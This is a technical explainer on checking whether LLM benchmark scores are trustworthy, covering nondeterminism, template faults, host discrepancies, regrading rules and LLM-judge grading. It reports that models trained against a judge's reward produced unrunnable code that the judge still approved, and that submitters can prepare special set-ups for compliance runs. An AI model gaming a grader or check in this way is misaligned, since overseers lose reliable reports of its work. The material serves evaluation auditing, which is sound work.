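MLPerf describes the compliance tests as a basic level of assurance that complements outside audits, and says they can detect anomalies but not diagnose them. Because the submitter runs the tests and knows which run is the compliance run, they are much better at catching accidental faults than at catching someone who prepares a special set-up for that run.

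### Why an unchanged score is ambiguous

If a tester replaces a component and the score stays the same, the system may never have used that component. It may also have used the component but had another part that could do the same job (redundancy), or a later component may have hidden the difference (masking). For example, if a calculator recomputes every sum the model writes, replacing Alder-8B with a model that is worse at arithmetic could leave the score unchanged.

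*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) reports the masking problem in an audit of an agent that manages investments in a simulated market. The agent has four components, none of which is a language model. A detector estimates whether the market is rising, stagnant or in crisis, a trained generator produces scenarios for future returns, a runtime gate accepts or rejects the scenarios, and an allocator chooses the portfolio. The simulator records the true state of the market, so Alzahrani could substitute it for the detector's estimate.

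The audit measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the volatility of returns. The changes below come from several experiments with different numbers of simulated runs, so small differences between these changes mean little.

| Change to the agent | Change in Sharpe ratio |
|---|---:|
| Give the generator the true market state | +0.04 ± 0.15 |
| Remove the limit on trading | −0.09 |
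| Draw 4,096 scenarios instead of 512 | −0.03 |
| Replace the generator's output with past returns from the same market state | +0.68 |

Only replacing the whole generator helped. The detector was poor, though a developer who saw only the first row might conclude that it was good enough. In the version of the market with the most extreme losses, it recognised only 7% of crisis days. But even when the generator received the true state, it reproduced just 29% of the difference in average returns between rising markets and crises, so it would have hidden most of the benefit of a better detector.

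According to Alzahrani, the gain from replacing the generator supports the claim that value was being lost there. A perfect detector produced no gain, so Alzahrani considers the detector's importance "unresolved", which is different from "unsupported". Settling the question would require improving the detector and the generator together.

A benchmark can also fail to show an improvement. When the simulated investor could only switch between two fixed portfolios, perfect knowledge of the market added 0.07 ± 0.08 to the Sharpe ratio, which is consistent with no improvement. When the investor had a separate portfolio for each market state, the same knowledge added 0.28 ± 0.08. Similarly, replacing Alder-8B with a much weaker model might not change the score on a test of single-digit addition.

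In the same audit, Alzahrani bypassed the runtime gate, so the agent used scenarios that nothing had checked. Every portfolio still satisfied the trading rules, and the largest fall in value was 9.9%, the lowest such figure among the attacks and controls listed. The comparison used only five unpaired simulated runs per version, so it could have missed moderate harm. It still shows that confirming a check ran requires evidence other than good results, such as a count of the gate's decisions.

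Bypassing the generator might improve this agent's results. If the gate keeps rejecting the scenarios, the agent uses resampled past returns instead. In a separate comparison, a method of that general kind scored 0.85, while the agent with its trained generator scored 0.56.

### A backup route inside the model

A single set of weights can contain redundancy. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied a language model about the size of GPT-2 on the simple task of choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. The model has 144 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Somani selected two that seemed to matter and replaced their learned attention patterns with short, readable programs.

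After replacing the heads with two programs, Somani retrained the whole model until it got all 1,280 test prompts right. Removing both programs then changed none of its decisions. The model seemed to have learned to bypass them, as had happened in a much smaller model with about 8,000 parameters.

Somani then tested the model from before the programs were installed. With the two original heads removed, it still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right (98.1%), compared with about 640 for guessing. Most of the backup route therefore existed from the start, and the retraining only extended it to the remaining 24 prompts.

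To prevent this, Somani froze all the parameters outside the programs and recorded their hashes. Training could then change only parameters that have no effect once the programs are removed. The finished model got all 1,280 prompts right with the programs and 1,256 without them, the same as before. The backup route still existed, but the training couldn't have strengthened it.

Whether a component is necessary depends on what else is available. In the full model, the backup route made the two heads almost unnecessary. In a small circuit that Somani isolated, removing one head reduced the result to 640, the same as guessing, while removing the other changed nothing.

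A removal test can't show whether a component was already being bypassed or a backup took over when it was removed, because the removal itself may trigger the backup. Leaving the component running and marking its output is more informative. The tester of Alder-8B could fine-tune a copy to end every reply with the word "alder" and run the benchmark with that copy. This change causes no failure, so it doesn't trigger the fallback. Of the 100 replies, only the ten from Cedar-L would lack the mark. The marked copy is a different checkpoint, so its score shouldn't replace the original one.

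### How many questions to check

Some of these tests take too long to apply to a whole benchmark, so the tester checks a sample. Suppose a bypass affects a random share f of the items, and a check always detects it on an affected item. A single check misses the bypass with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss it with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding at least one affected item, the chance of finding none must be 0.05 or less. This takes ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f) checks, rounded up, where f is the fraction of items affected.

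| Share of items affected | Checks needed for 95% detection |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 8% | 36 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 20% | 14 |

Dividing 3 by the share gives nearly the same numbers. Artificial Analysis reported a fallback on 8% of tasks for Claude Fable 5, and at that share a tester would need 36 checks. On a small benchmark, a tester who never checks the same question twice needs slightly fewer. For Alder-8B, with ten affected questions out of 100, 25 checks are enough.

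If a check detects only half of the affected items, the tester has to halve f in the formula, so an 8% bypass takes 74 checks instead of 36. Finding nothing in 59 checks is good evidence that the share is below about 5%, but not that there is no bypass.

The formula also assumes that every item has the same chance of being checked. Bypasses often cluster by subject, as they did for Fable 5, whose classifiers mostly stopped science questions. If a benchmark has ten subjects with 100 questions each, and a bypass affects only 80 of the biology questions, the overall share is 8%. A tester who draws 36 questions at random from all 1,000 still has about a 95% chance of detecting the bypass.

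But testers often save time by checking only a few subjects. If a tester picks three subjects at random and checks 12 questions in each, there is a 70% chance that biology isn't among them, and then all 36 checks will miss the fault in biology. The checks are no longer independent, because each choice of subject decides the outcome of 12 of them. Faults can also cluster in time. If a server's memory fills up gradually, the crashes come near the end of the run, and checking the first 36 questions will find none.

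Checking every subject separately solves the first problem. In the biology example, two random questions from each of the ten subjects would be enough, or 20 checks in total, because there is only about a 4% chance that the bypass affects neither biology question. If the bypass affected 8% of the biology questions instead of 80%, the tester would need around 36 checks in biology alone, or 360 across all ten subjects if they didn't know which one to suspect.

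## Repeat runs: how far the same weights give the same answers

An outsider who can't disable or replace a component can often repeat the run instead. If the repeat gives a similar score, the named weights can reach that score with those settings.

But a matching score doesn't show that the same model produced the original answers. In the first Alder-8B test, ten of the 100 questions crashed and Cedar-L answered them instead. Suppose someone repeats the test on a machine with more memory. Nothing crashes, Alder-8B answers every question itself, and it gets nine of those ten right, so the score is 72% again.

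A mismatch is hard to read too, because the same weights can give different text on the same machine.

### Rounding and near-ties

The same model can give different replies to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where the runtime always picks the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a large Qwen3 model received the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

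All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, just after Feynman's date of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Imagine a computer that keeps three. Alder-8B has just written "6 × 14 = 84," and the score for "and" as the next token is the sum of 12.3, 0.04 and −2.4. The exact total is 9.94, but the computer's total depends on the order of the additions:

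- 12.3 + 0.04 is 12.34, which the computer stores as 12.3. Taking away 2.4 leaves 9.90.
- 12.3 − 2.4 is 9.90. Adding 0.04 gives 9.94, which fits in three digits.

Suppose that "so" has a score of 9.92. The runtime then picks "so" with the first order but "and" with the second. The model computes each token from the ones before it, so everything after this point can differ. One reply might continue "and 84 − 3 = 81", while the other explains the subtraction in a full sentence. Both of these replies end at 81, but another might make an error and never correct it.

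Real models add up thousands of numbers at a time and keep more digits than this. The resulting differences are usually far too small to change a choice, but a long reply contains hundreds or thousands of choices, and one near-tie is enough to make it diverge.

### Why the order of additions changes

Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU) and got identical results each time. The calculations that a language model normally needs to produce a token also don't depend on which GPU core finishes first. The lab concluded that a common explanation for differences between repeat runs, that a GPU's many cores add their results in whatever order they finish, is incomplete.

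The order of addition usually changes because the batch size changes. A server processes several users' requests in a batch and divides the work according to the batch's size. With many requests, each core might add up all the numbers for one request. With few requests, that would leave some cores idle, so the runtime might instead split a sum of 1,000 numbers into four groups of 250 and combine the subtotals, which changes where rounding happens.

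A server that received the same requests at the same moments would repeat its output. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which discusses randomness in AI agents, points out that the calculation can be deterministic for a given batch, but users can't control which batch a request joins. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove the variation between batches, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens.

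Sending requests one at a time can still leave differences between runs, because many runtimes reuse saved calculations from a prefix cache when a prompt starts the same way as an earlier one. In Thinking Machines Lab's example, a kernel processes text in blocks of 32 tokens, so it needs four blocks to read 128 tokens at once. If 80 are already cached and it handles the other 48 separately, the first part takes three blocks and the second takes two, so the kernel adds up five subtotals instead of four. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated this effect by sending every request alone and in a fixed order, and still found differences between cached and uncached runs.

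Changing the chip, the software version or the number of chips a model is divided among can also change the order. A replay on "the same model" may therefore differ from the original run in several of these ways at once.

### How many answers change

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of load alone, keeping the weights, software and chips the same. It ran the 1,319 GSM8K problems at temperature zero on SGLang, a common runtime, sending them eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all together.

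| Model | Problems with different text | Problems with a different answer | Accuracy at the three loads |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 | 33 | 93.71%, 93.93%, 94.01% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 | 16 | 94.69%, 94.92%, 94.62% |

Requiring identical text would have rejected 60% of the first model's replies, even though nothing was wrong. Only 2.5% of its final answers changed, and its accuracy stayed within 0.3 points because gains on some problems offset losses on others.

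These problems are fairly easy for both models. On a harder test with longer replies, there are more chances for replies to diverge, and two replies that diverge are less likely to both reach the right answer, so the score could vary more. The kind of rounding measured here is unlikely to explain the 16.6-point gap that Pape and colleagues found between Ollama and the reference library.

### Runtimes that can repeat themselves exactly

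A calculation is batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same result whatever other requests share its batch. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this in September 2025 by rewriting the kernels that add up long lists of numbers. Its attention kernel always splits the sum of 1,000 numbers into three groups of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. With the new kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

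SGLang added a similar mode within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of Qwen3-8B in which one set of prompts produced up to 18 different replies in 50 ordinary trials, but only one reply in the new mode. The runtime vLLM also has such a mode. As of November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes it as a beta feature and lists the models on which the developers have checked it.

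Exact repetition takes longer, though estimates of the cost vary widely.

| Measured by | Runtime in its deterministic mode | Cost compared with the ordinary mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | vLLM with the new kernels | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 replies |
| LMSYS, 2025 | SGLang | 34% longer on average |
| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | SGLang | 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per output token |
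| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | vLLM | 2.8 to 10.3 times as long per output token |

The later figures come from different test conditions, so they don't show that the modes got slower. LMSYS timed a small model on one chip with the prefix cache off, and *Same Request, Different Answer* points out that the published slowdown therefore doesn't account for the cache. Xin and colleagues ran larger models on four chips, with the cache on and requests arriving as they would at a real service. Their largest slowdowns also came from servers that received requests faster than they could handle them, so the queue kept growing.

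When a service processes requests in batches, one request that needs exact repeatability can slow down the others. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding a single deterministic request forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. It instead generates tokens at full speed, checks them using a fixed order of additions, and redoes any that fail. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape, so the runtime can keep using fast kernels whose results would otherwise change with batch size.

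Xin and colleagues' own system, Detent, relies on many fast kernels already being batch-invariant. Results vary because the runtime switches between kernels as the batch changes. Detent finds the few values that control the choice of kernel and fixes them before the service starts. In the team's tests, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as an ordinary runtime. The operator has to tune those values to the expected traffic, and a poor match took up to four times as long as a good one.

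For a benchmark of a thousand questions, even a threefold slowdown is often acceptable. The tester should still check that the mode works on their machine and model. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) tested an early version of vLLM's mode on several small models and found none of them batch-invariant. The current versions of both modes passed Xin and colleagues' main tests, which compared the probabilities of the first 16 output tokens in up to 26 situations. But when the team used random sampling with a fixed seed, SGLang's mode gave different results in all 20 cases where another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

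A deterministic mode helps with a repeat run only if it was also on during the original run. If the tester of Alder-8B ran the benchmark in the ordinary mode, nobody can recreate the batches, because the evaluation record doesn't show which requests the server processed together at each step. Even with the mode on, the repeat has to use the same software, the same kind of chip and the same number of chips.

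### When the model reads different numbers

Unlike rounding, which changes how the runtime processes a prompt, a fault in the tokenizer or chat template changes the prompt itself, so no deterministic mode can correct it.

Suppose a user asks Alder-8B "What is 84 − 3?" Using an invented vocabulary, the tokenizer encodes the question as tokens 412 ("What is"), 390 ("84"), 56 ("−"), 31 ("3") and 15 ("?"). The chat template adds token 1 at the start of the text, 5 to open the user's turn, 6 to close it and 7 to open the model's reply.

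| What happened | Token IDs that the model receives |
|---|---|
| Prompt built as in training | 1, 5, 412, 390, 56, 31, 15, 6, 7 |
| Template and runtime both add a start token | 1, 1, 5, 412, 390, 56, 31, 15, 6, 7 |
| Template leaves out the token that opens the reply | 1, 5, 412, 390, 56, 31, 15, 6 |
| Tokenizer reads the user-turn marker as ordinary text | 1, 88, 240, 89, 412, 390, 56, 31, 15, 6, 7 |

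The doubled start token in the second row is the Ollama fault that lowered one model's score by 7.35 points. In the third row, the prompt lacks the token that marks the start of the model's turn. The model may generate that token, or it may continue writing as the user. The error in the last row can occur when someone loads a tokenizer from a different release, in which the marker is not a special token. The model then receives three tokens of punctuation and text instead of the single token it was trained on.

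In all four cases, the conversation log could contain the same question in the same words. A model can often handle a slightly unfamiliar prompt with only slightly worse results.

Templates can also differ between training and serving even when the software works as intended. For example, the developer may have trained Alder-8B with a standing instruction at the top of every conversation, and the host may leave it out. The tester can catch this by building the same prompt with the developer's code and the host's code, then comparing the token IDs.

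Converting tokens to text and back can also change the model's input. Suppose Alder-8B generates 81 as two tokens, 23 ("8") and 18 ("1"), and the harness saves the text "81". When the user asks a follow-up question, the harness sends the whole conversation back, and the tokenizer encodes "81" as a single token, 387. The model now receives a different token sequence from the one it generated, even though the text is the same.

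This can also spoil a later check of the run. Someone working from the saved text would calculate the model's probability of writing token 387. If that is one in a thousand, the reply looks as though it came from a different model, even though Alder-8B wrote 23 and then 18, each with high probability. The evaluation record should therefore include the token IDs of both prompts and replies.

A tester can find which software layer causes a difference by changing one layer at a time. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) uses this design with three small models. It sends prompts directly to a model loaded in memory, then to the same loaded copy through a convenience wrapper from the same library. Any difference must come from the wrapper, for example from its prompt handling or default settings. The comparison with Ollama isolates the cause less well, because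 Ollama needs the weights in another file format and has its own tokenizer.

### One open model at several hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can sell access to it under the same name. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis compared hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Several hosts scored 93.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0%, and CompactifAI, which specialises in compressed models, 36.7%.

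The repeated runs exposed a 13-point gap, but the explanation came from a Microsoft engineer who could see the server. Azure was using an older version of vLLM that ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, so every request ran at medium effort even though the testers had asked for high.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, published a tool in 2025 for checking hosts of Kimi K2. The tool concentrates on tool calls, in which a model asks another program to do something such as search a database. It sends the same requests to Moonshot's own service and to another host, and then computes two measures. One is the share of the host's tool calls that are in the required format. The other is an F1 score for whether the host's model calls a tool on the same occasions as Moonshot's:

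F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. We shouldn't expect even a faultless host to reach 100%, because Moonshot's own service can make different calls when it gets the same request twice.

In October 2025, Linian Wang reported on the vLLM blog that Kimi K2 made more than 1,200 valid tool calls in this test on Moonshot's service and 218 on vLLM. One cause was that vLLM dropped the option that adds the token opening the model's reply, the fault listed in the third row of the table above. vLLM also turned empty messages into stray text in the prompt, and its parser was too strict about how the model labelled its calls. Fixes to the software raised the number of valid calls to 971 without any change to the weights.

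Both comparisons used the developer's or an independent tester's run as the reference, and both found ordinary software mistakes. A host could also serve a cheaper model on purpose, and detecting that takes statistical tests designed for a host that may not cooperate.

### Faults that a replay can repeat

A runtime must track thousands of tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as a block of weights or the intermediate results for one request. If it loses track of one, an operation may read the wrong array, or the right array at the wrong time. *TensorBound* (Li, Sha and Chen, 2026) studied such faults in IREE, XLA and PyTorch, three families of software that translate models into programs for particular chips and run them. It didn't cover serving programs such as vLLM.

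The study began with 7,509 public records (6,816 bug reports and 693 security notices). A language model sorted them in two separate reviews, and a third review settled disagreements, which left 780. In several further rounds, a model proposed removals and two human reviewers checked each one, until 264 reports remained. To estimate how many cases the first filter had missed, the two reviewers also read 600 of the 6,729 rejected records and found four genuine cases. This rate suggests that the filter missed about 45 cases and caught roughly 85%, though the true share could be from 70% to 95%.

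Of the 264 reports, 162 had a repair that the team could trace. Some described the same error, so these came to 149 distinct causes. Three kinds accounted for 103 of them:

- In 37 cases, the software skipped a check before taking a shortcut, such as overwriting an array that another operation still needed.
- In 35, it used a wrong mapping, such as an incorrect position in memory.
- In 31, it lost information that a later step depended on, such as an instruction to copy an array first.

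Only 23 of the 149 causes were mainly about connecting values to the right operation. In one, IREE numbered its arrays with gaps but used those numbers as positions in a list without gaps, so an operation could get the wrong array or none.

Another fault in IREE could make a program compute with old parameter values. When the program supplied new values, IREE could reuse an old block of memory without writing the new values into it. If the parameters were a model's weights, the answers would come from a previous version of the model.

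Wrong results or states were the main symptom in 168 of the 264 reports, compared with 41 for crashes and rejected operations. These counts don't show that most such faults are silent, because for PyTorch the team collected only reports that the project had already labelled as silent errors. The team also warns against using the counts to estimate how common the faults are.

A tensor fault in the compiled program can recur on every run. Of the 149 causes, 101 lay in the compiler. A replay with the same software could therefore reproduce a wrong score exactly, especially with batch-invariant kernels. Repeating at least part of a benchmark with an unrelated runtime is more informative, because that runtime is unlikely to contain the same bug.

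### How close a replay needs to be

A replay needs a rule that tolerates rounding but still detects a wrong template or a compressed model. Converting the prompt to token IDs involves no rounding, so the IDs should match exactly, and there's little point in comparing replies until they do.

For the replies, the tester can compare probabilities instead of text. Once a free-running replay picks a different token at a near-tie, the rest of its text is no longer comparable. The tester therefore feeds the model the saved reply one token at a time and records the probability it assigns to each saved token. Suppose Alder-8B originally wrote "and" at some point. If the replay gives "and" 49.5% and "so" 50.5%, the model would now pick "so", and rounding is a good explanation. If the replay gives "and" only 0.1%, something other than rounding has changed.

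The threshold should come from measurements of how far the probabilities move when the reference checkpoint runs under light and heavy load and on every kind of chip the claim covers. The tester can also check the threshold against a set-up known to be wrong, such as a four-bit copy. If its probabilities fall inside the allowed range, the threshold is too loose to detect compression.

This method needs a saved reply in token form and a runtime that reports probabilities. Where only grades are available, the tester can compare scores, but should pair the questions. Suppose Alder-8B gets 70 of 100 questions right in one run, with no fallback, and 66 in a replay. It lost seven questions and gained three. If n is the number of questions, b the number lost and c the number gained, then:

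difference = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The difference is 4 points with a standard error of about 3.1, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to +10 points. The replay is consistent with both no change and a ten-point loss. With the same proportions on a test of 1,319 questions, the interval would be about 2 to 6 points, and rounding would be a poor explanation for the difference.

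Xin and colleagues used this paired method to compare Detent with SGLang's deterministic mode. The differences in GSM8K accuracy ranged from −0.15 to +0.53 points, and every interval lay between −0.92 and +1.02 points. Reporting the intervals is more useful than reporting "no significant difference" because readers can see how large a loss the test could have missed.

Several repeats of each set-up are better than one, especially at temperatures above zero, where the runtime picks tokens partly at random. The tester should decide on the number of repeats and the acceptable gap before seeing any results.

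If the replay falls outside the range, the tester can infer little about the cause from the size of the gap, because a missing token, an ignored setting, a compressed checkpoint and a compiler fault can each lower the score by ten points. The quickest way to narrow it down is to change one thing at a time, starting with whatever is easiest to compare: the saved grades, then the prompt's token IDs, the settings, the runtime version and finally the hardware. If the score recovers when the tester restores the old runtime, the runtime change probably caused the gap. With a remote host, the tester can change only the request and may have to ask the host for the rest, as with Azure.

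## Grading again: from saved output to published claim

A repeat run produces new replies, so a changed score could come from the model, the runtime or the marking. If the tester saved the raw outputs, anyone can mark them again, and any change in the score must then come from the marking.

### One reply, two grades

In 2023, a user of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, questioned its scores on a reading test called DROP. The correct answer to one question was 10. The model Mistral 7B wrote "10", left a blank line and then began an unrelated passage about a basketball team's 2006–07 season (discussion under *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update*, 2023).

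| Extraction rule | Extracted answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Take the whole reply | "10" and the start of a new passage | Wrong |
| Stop at the word "Passage:" | 10 | Correct |

Both rules are defensible. A user would receive the whole reply, and a model that doesn't stop when it should is less useful. But a model without chat training tends to continue the pattern of its prompt, and the extra text doesn't show whether it understood the question. The leaderboard's staff replied that they had found other problems with the DROP scores too.

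Faults in answer extraction can change a score substantially. In July 2024, invalid-access asked in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* (2024) why Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored only 2.72% on the leaderboard's hardest mathematics problems. The leaderboard later showed 31%. When MaziyarPanahi asked about a mismatch in the published files in *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, a staff member said the team had fixed a fault in answer extraction. The model's replies were the same, so the team only had to extract the answers again and recompute the average. In February 2025, Hugging Face switched to a new mathematics grader and re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted, according to its *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025).

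A fault like this doesn't affect every model equally. In April 2025, Artificial Analysis began to accept "The best answer is A" as a valid reply to multiple-choice questions. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Llama 4 Scout's score on the company's index rose from 36 to 43, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 49 to 50, which narrowed the gap between them from 13 points to seven.

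### From grades to a percentage

Suppose Alder-8B answers all 100 questions itself and gets 70 right. A tester then regrades the saved replies several times, changing one grading rule each time and keeping the earlier changes.

| Step | Change | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| None | Original marking | 70% |
| Extraction | Ignore everything after a new "Problem:" heading | 75% |
| Grading | Accept "81 rolls" where the reference is "81" | 78% |
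| Aggregation | Give each topic equal weight, instead of each question | 67.5% |

The last row assumes that the test has 80 arithmetic questions, of which Alder-8B got 68 right (85%), and 20 geometry questions, of which it got 10 right (50%). The two percentages average 67.5%. From the same replies, the tester could truthfully write that Alder-8B scores 78% on school mathematics, 67.5% across topics or 85% on arithmetic.

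Readers often can't see which average a leaderboard uses. In *MMLU reproducibility issue*, ykoreeda (2023) tried to reproduce the Open LLM Leaderboard's figures for the multiple-choice test MMLU. A plain average of the subject scores didn't match the leaderboard's total, and the staff replied that they processed the results further.

Composite scores add choices about how to combine results. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* explains that version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' index gives four categories 25% each. One component is an Elo rating, which comes from head-to-head comparisons and shifts as new models arrive. The company freezes that rating for the official total but lets the published rating change, so a reader who recalculates the total from the page may get a slightly different number. According to Liquid AI's *Evaluation Methodology*, the company leaves its own four-test average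 blank if any of the four scores is missing. Otherwise, a model's average could rise because its worst test failed to run.

### Three versions of MMLU

The conflicting MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B come from a 2023 dispute. Users had noticed that the Open LLM Leaderboard's scores for the LLaMA models were far below those in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company ran three programs for the same test on the same models.

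The prompts were nearly identical, apart from details such as the word "Choices:" before the options. The programs differed more in how they turned the model's probabilities into an answer:

- The original code, from UC Berkeley, compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest.
- HELM, from Stanford, took the most probable next token out of the model's entire vocabulary. If that token wasn't the right letter, the answer was wrong.
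- The January 2023 version of the LM Evaluation Harness compared the probabilities of the complete options, meaning each letter followed by its text.

One MMLU question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. Option A, "via protein transporters called GLUT4", is right, and option C is "via hexokinase". Suppose a model gives a 40% probability to "The" as the next token, 25% to "A" and 15% to "C". The Berkeley code compares only the letters' probabilities, so it selects A and marks the model right. HELM selects the most likely token overall, "The", and marks the model wrong.

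The Harness also has to multiply in the probability of the text after each letter. A longer text usually has a lower probability, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. If the text of A has a probability of 0.1% and the text of C has 1%, the totals are 0.025% for A and 0.15% for C. The Harness picks C and marks the model wrong. (Some programs adjust for length to reduce this effect.)

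| Model | Berkeley | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon 40B came third with the Berkeley code and HELM but first with the Harness. GPT-NeoX 20B scored close to the 25% expected from guessing with the first two programs, and about seven points higher with the Harness. Perhaps GPT-NeoX could recognise a plausible answer but couldn't match it to a letter. Hugging Face didn't test the prompts and scoring rules separately, so the table can't confirm this.

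Programmers then rewrote the Harness's version of MMLU to match the Berkeley code, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models. Comparing MMLU scores remained a problem, however. In May 2024, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still objected to developers reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompts, and it published all its raw prompts and predictions.

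A tester who had saved only the letter "A" for the glucose question couldn't have worked out which option the Harness would have chosen, because that requires the probabilities of all four complete options. Testers can re-grade an answer only with rules whose inputs they saved.

### Grading code that can't run

A language model used as a grader may miss severe damage to the answers. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) repeated an earlier evaluation of three models on 421 Python problems. The models were Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and two copies of it that had been trained further. One copy was rewarded when its code passed tests, and the other when a larger language model approved of its code.

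The earlier study had saved 32 answers per problem from each model. Fetanat downloaded the released checkpoints, generated 128 new answers per problem on different hardware, then saved and graded them. The share of invalid answers, which were empty or broke Python's grammar, stayed at about 0.4% for the base model. It rose from 0.42% to 66.90% for the judge-rewarded model and from 0.42% to 63.04% for the test-rewarded model. Most of the invalid answers had an extra closing bracket, which is enough to stop a program from running.

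The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the problem, a reference solution and the answer, but doesn't run the code. Fetanat measured Pass@32, an estimate of the share of problems for which the judge would approve at least one of 32 answers. Pass@32 fell only from 96.67% to 93.95% for the model rewarded by the judge.

The explanation is partly that the judge approved 60.56% of this model's invalid answers, and partly that Pass@32 needs only one approval. Even if a judge approved just 10% of answers, independently and at the same rate on every problem, the chance of at least one approval in 32 attempts would be 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%.

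Fetanat then marked the same new answers by several rules. These are the scores with 128 attempts per problem:

| Rule | Base model | Judge-rewarded model |
|---|---:|---:|
| The judge approves | 97.15% | 96.44% |
| The judge approves and the code is valid Python | 97.15% | 66.51% |
| The code passes the tests | 44.18% | 28.27% |

The judge marked the two runs separately, and Fetanat didn't have it mark the earlier answers again. Some of the 2.7-point fall in Pass@32 could therefore come from a change in the judging. In a smaller experiment that avoids this problem, Fetanat took saved answers from the base model, inserted an extra bracket into about 60% of them and had the judge mark them all. Pass@32 fell from 96.20% to 95.96%. When practically all the answers had an extra bracket, so that no program could run, Pass@32 was still 91.92%.

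Not every judge or score was this insensitive. A smaller judge's Pass@32 fell by about 16 points between the two runs. With one attempt per problem, the larger judge scored the base model at 84.12% and the judge-rewarded one at 68.10%.

Running the tests can also reject correct programs. For 257 of the problems, the prompt leaves out the function name that the tests call, so a correct program that uses another name fails. When Fetanat supplied the names and generated new answers, the base model's score on those problems rose from 12.45% to 79.38%.

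Fetanat doesn't treat any of these scores as a measure of what the original trained checkpoints could do, because the earlier study left no hashes of the checkpoints and no record of the tokenizer, the chat template or the rules for ending a reply. A corrupted file, a loading fault or a changed template could each have produced the extra brackets, so the cause of the damage remains unknown. The 28.27% describes a set of saved answers. Fetanat recommends that testers report the share of valid code beside any judge's score. This check takes little compute because it doesn't run the programs.

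### Keeping the judge fixed

A grade from a language model judge depends on the judge's version, its instructions and the text it receives. Fetanat published the judge's prompt with its hash and set the temperature to zero. The judge then regraded 1,280 of the base model's answers, and 99.69% of the new grades matched the saved ones.

That figure needs a baseline, because if a judge approves most answers, its grades from two runs will often match by chance. When Fetanat compared each new grade with a saved grade from a randomly chosen different problem, 76.09% still matched. The check is therefore good evidence that the saved grades belonged to the right answers, though it covered only the base model.

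Even with a fixed prompt, the judge may not receive the whole question. If the problem, reference and answer were too long together, Fetanat's program shortened the problem first, then the answer, and the judge would still reply with a 1 or a 0. In the original runs, the program also recorded a network failure as a 0. The second marking changed one saved 0 to a 1. Saving the judge's exact input and any errors makes both problems visible.

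Artificial Analysis names the grader for each of its tests, such as GPT-5.4 at low effort for HealthBench Professional. But in June 2026 it introduced a rotating panel of judges for its office-work test (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A panel's scores depend less on one judge's preferences, but scores from June and October may come from different judges. To compare them, a reader would need to know which judge marked each answer, or have one fixed panel mark both sets of answers.

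### Replies that end too early

Suppose ten of Alder-8B's 100 replies reach the length limit. It gets 68 of the other 90 right, and two of the ten unfinished replies already contain the right answer. Its score is 68% if unfinished replies count as wrong, 70% if the evaluator grades whatever text there is, and 75.6% if the tester leaves them out. Leaving them out can raise a model's score when it runs out of space on hard questions.

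Some models write out their reasoning between special tags before they answer. Liquid AI's evaluator removes this reasoning before it marks the answer. If the limit cuts off a reply in the middle of its reasoning, the evaluator removes the unfinished block. Usually nothing remains, and the reply fails.

However, some chat templates put the opening tag in the prompt, so the reply doesn't contain one and the evaluator grades all of the text. If Alder-8B's reasoning on the baker problem stops at "84 − 3 = 81, but I should check", a reply with the opening tag would lead to an empty answer and a zero, while a reply without it could lead to 81 and a point.

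Liquid AI handles this with a second, stricter count that marks such replies wrong, but it doesn't use that count for the published score. The evaluator receives the text and the reason each reply ended, but not the model's name, so the name can't affect the grade. When two models use different templates, readers should compare the strict counts as well.

### True numbers, wrong claims

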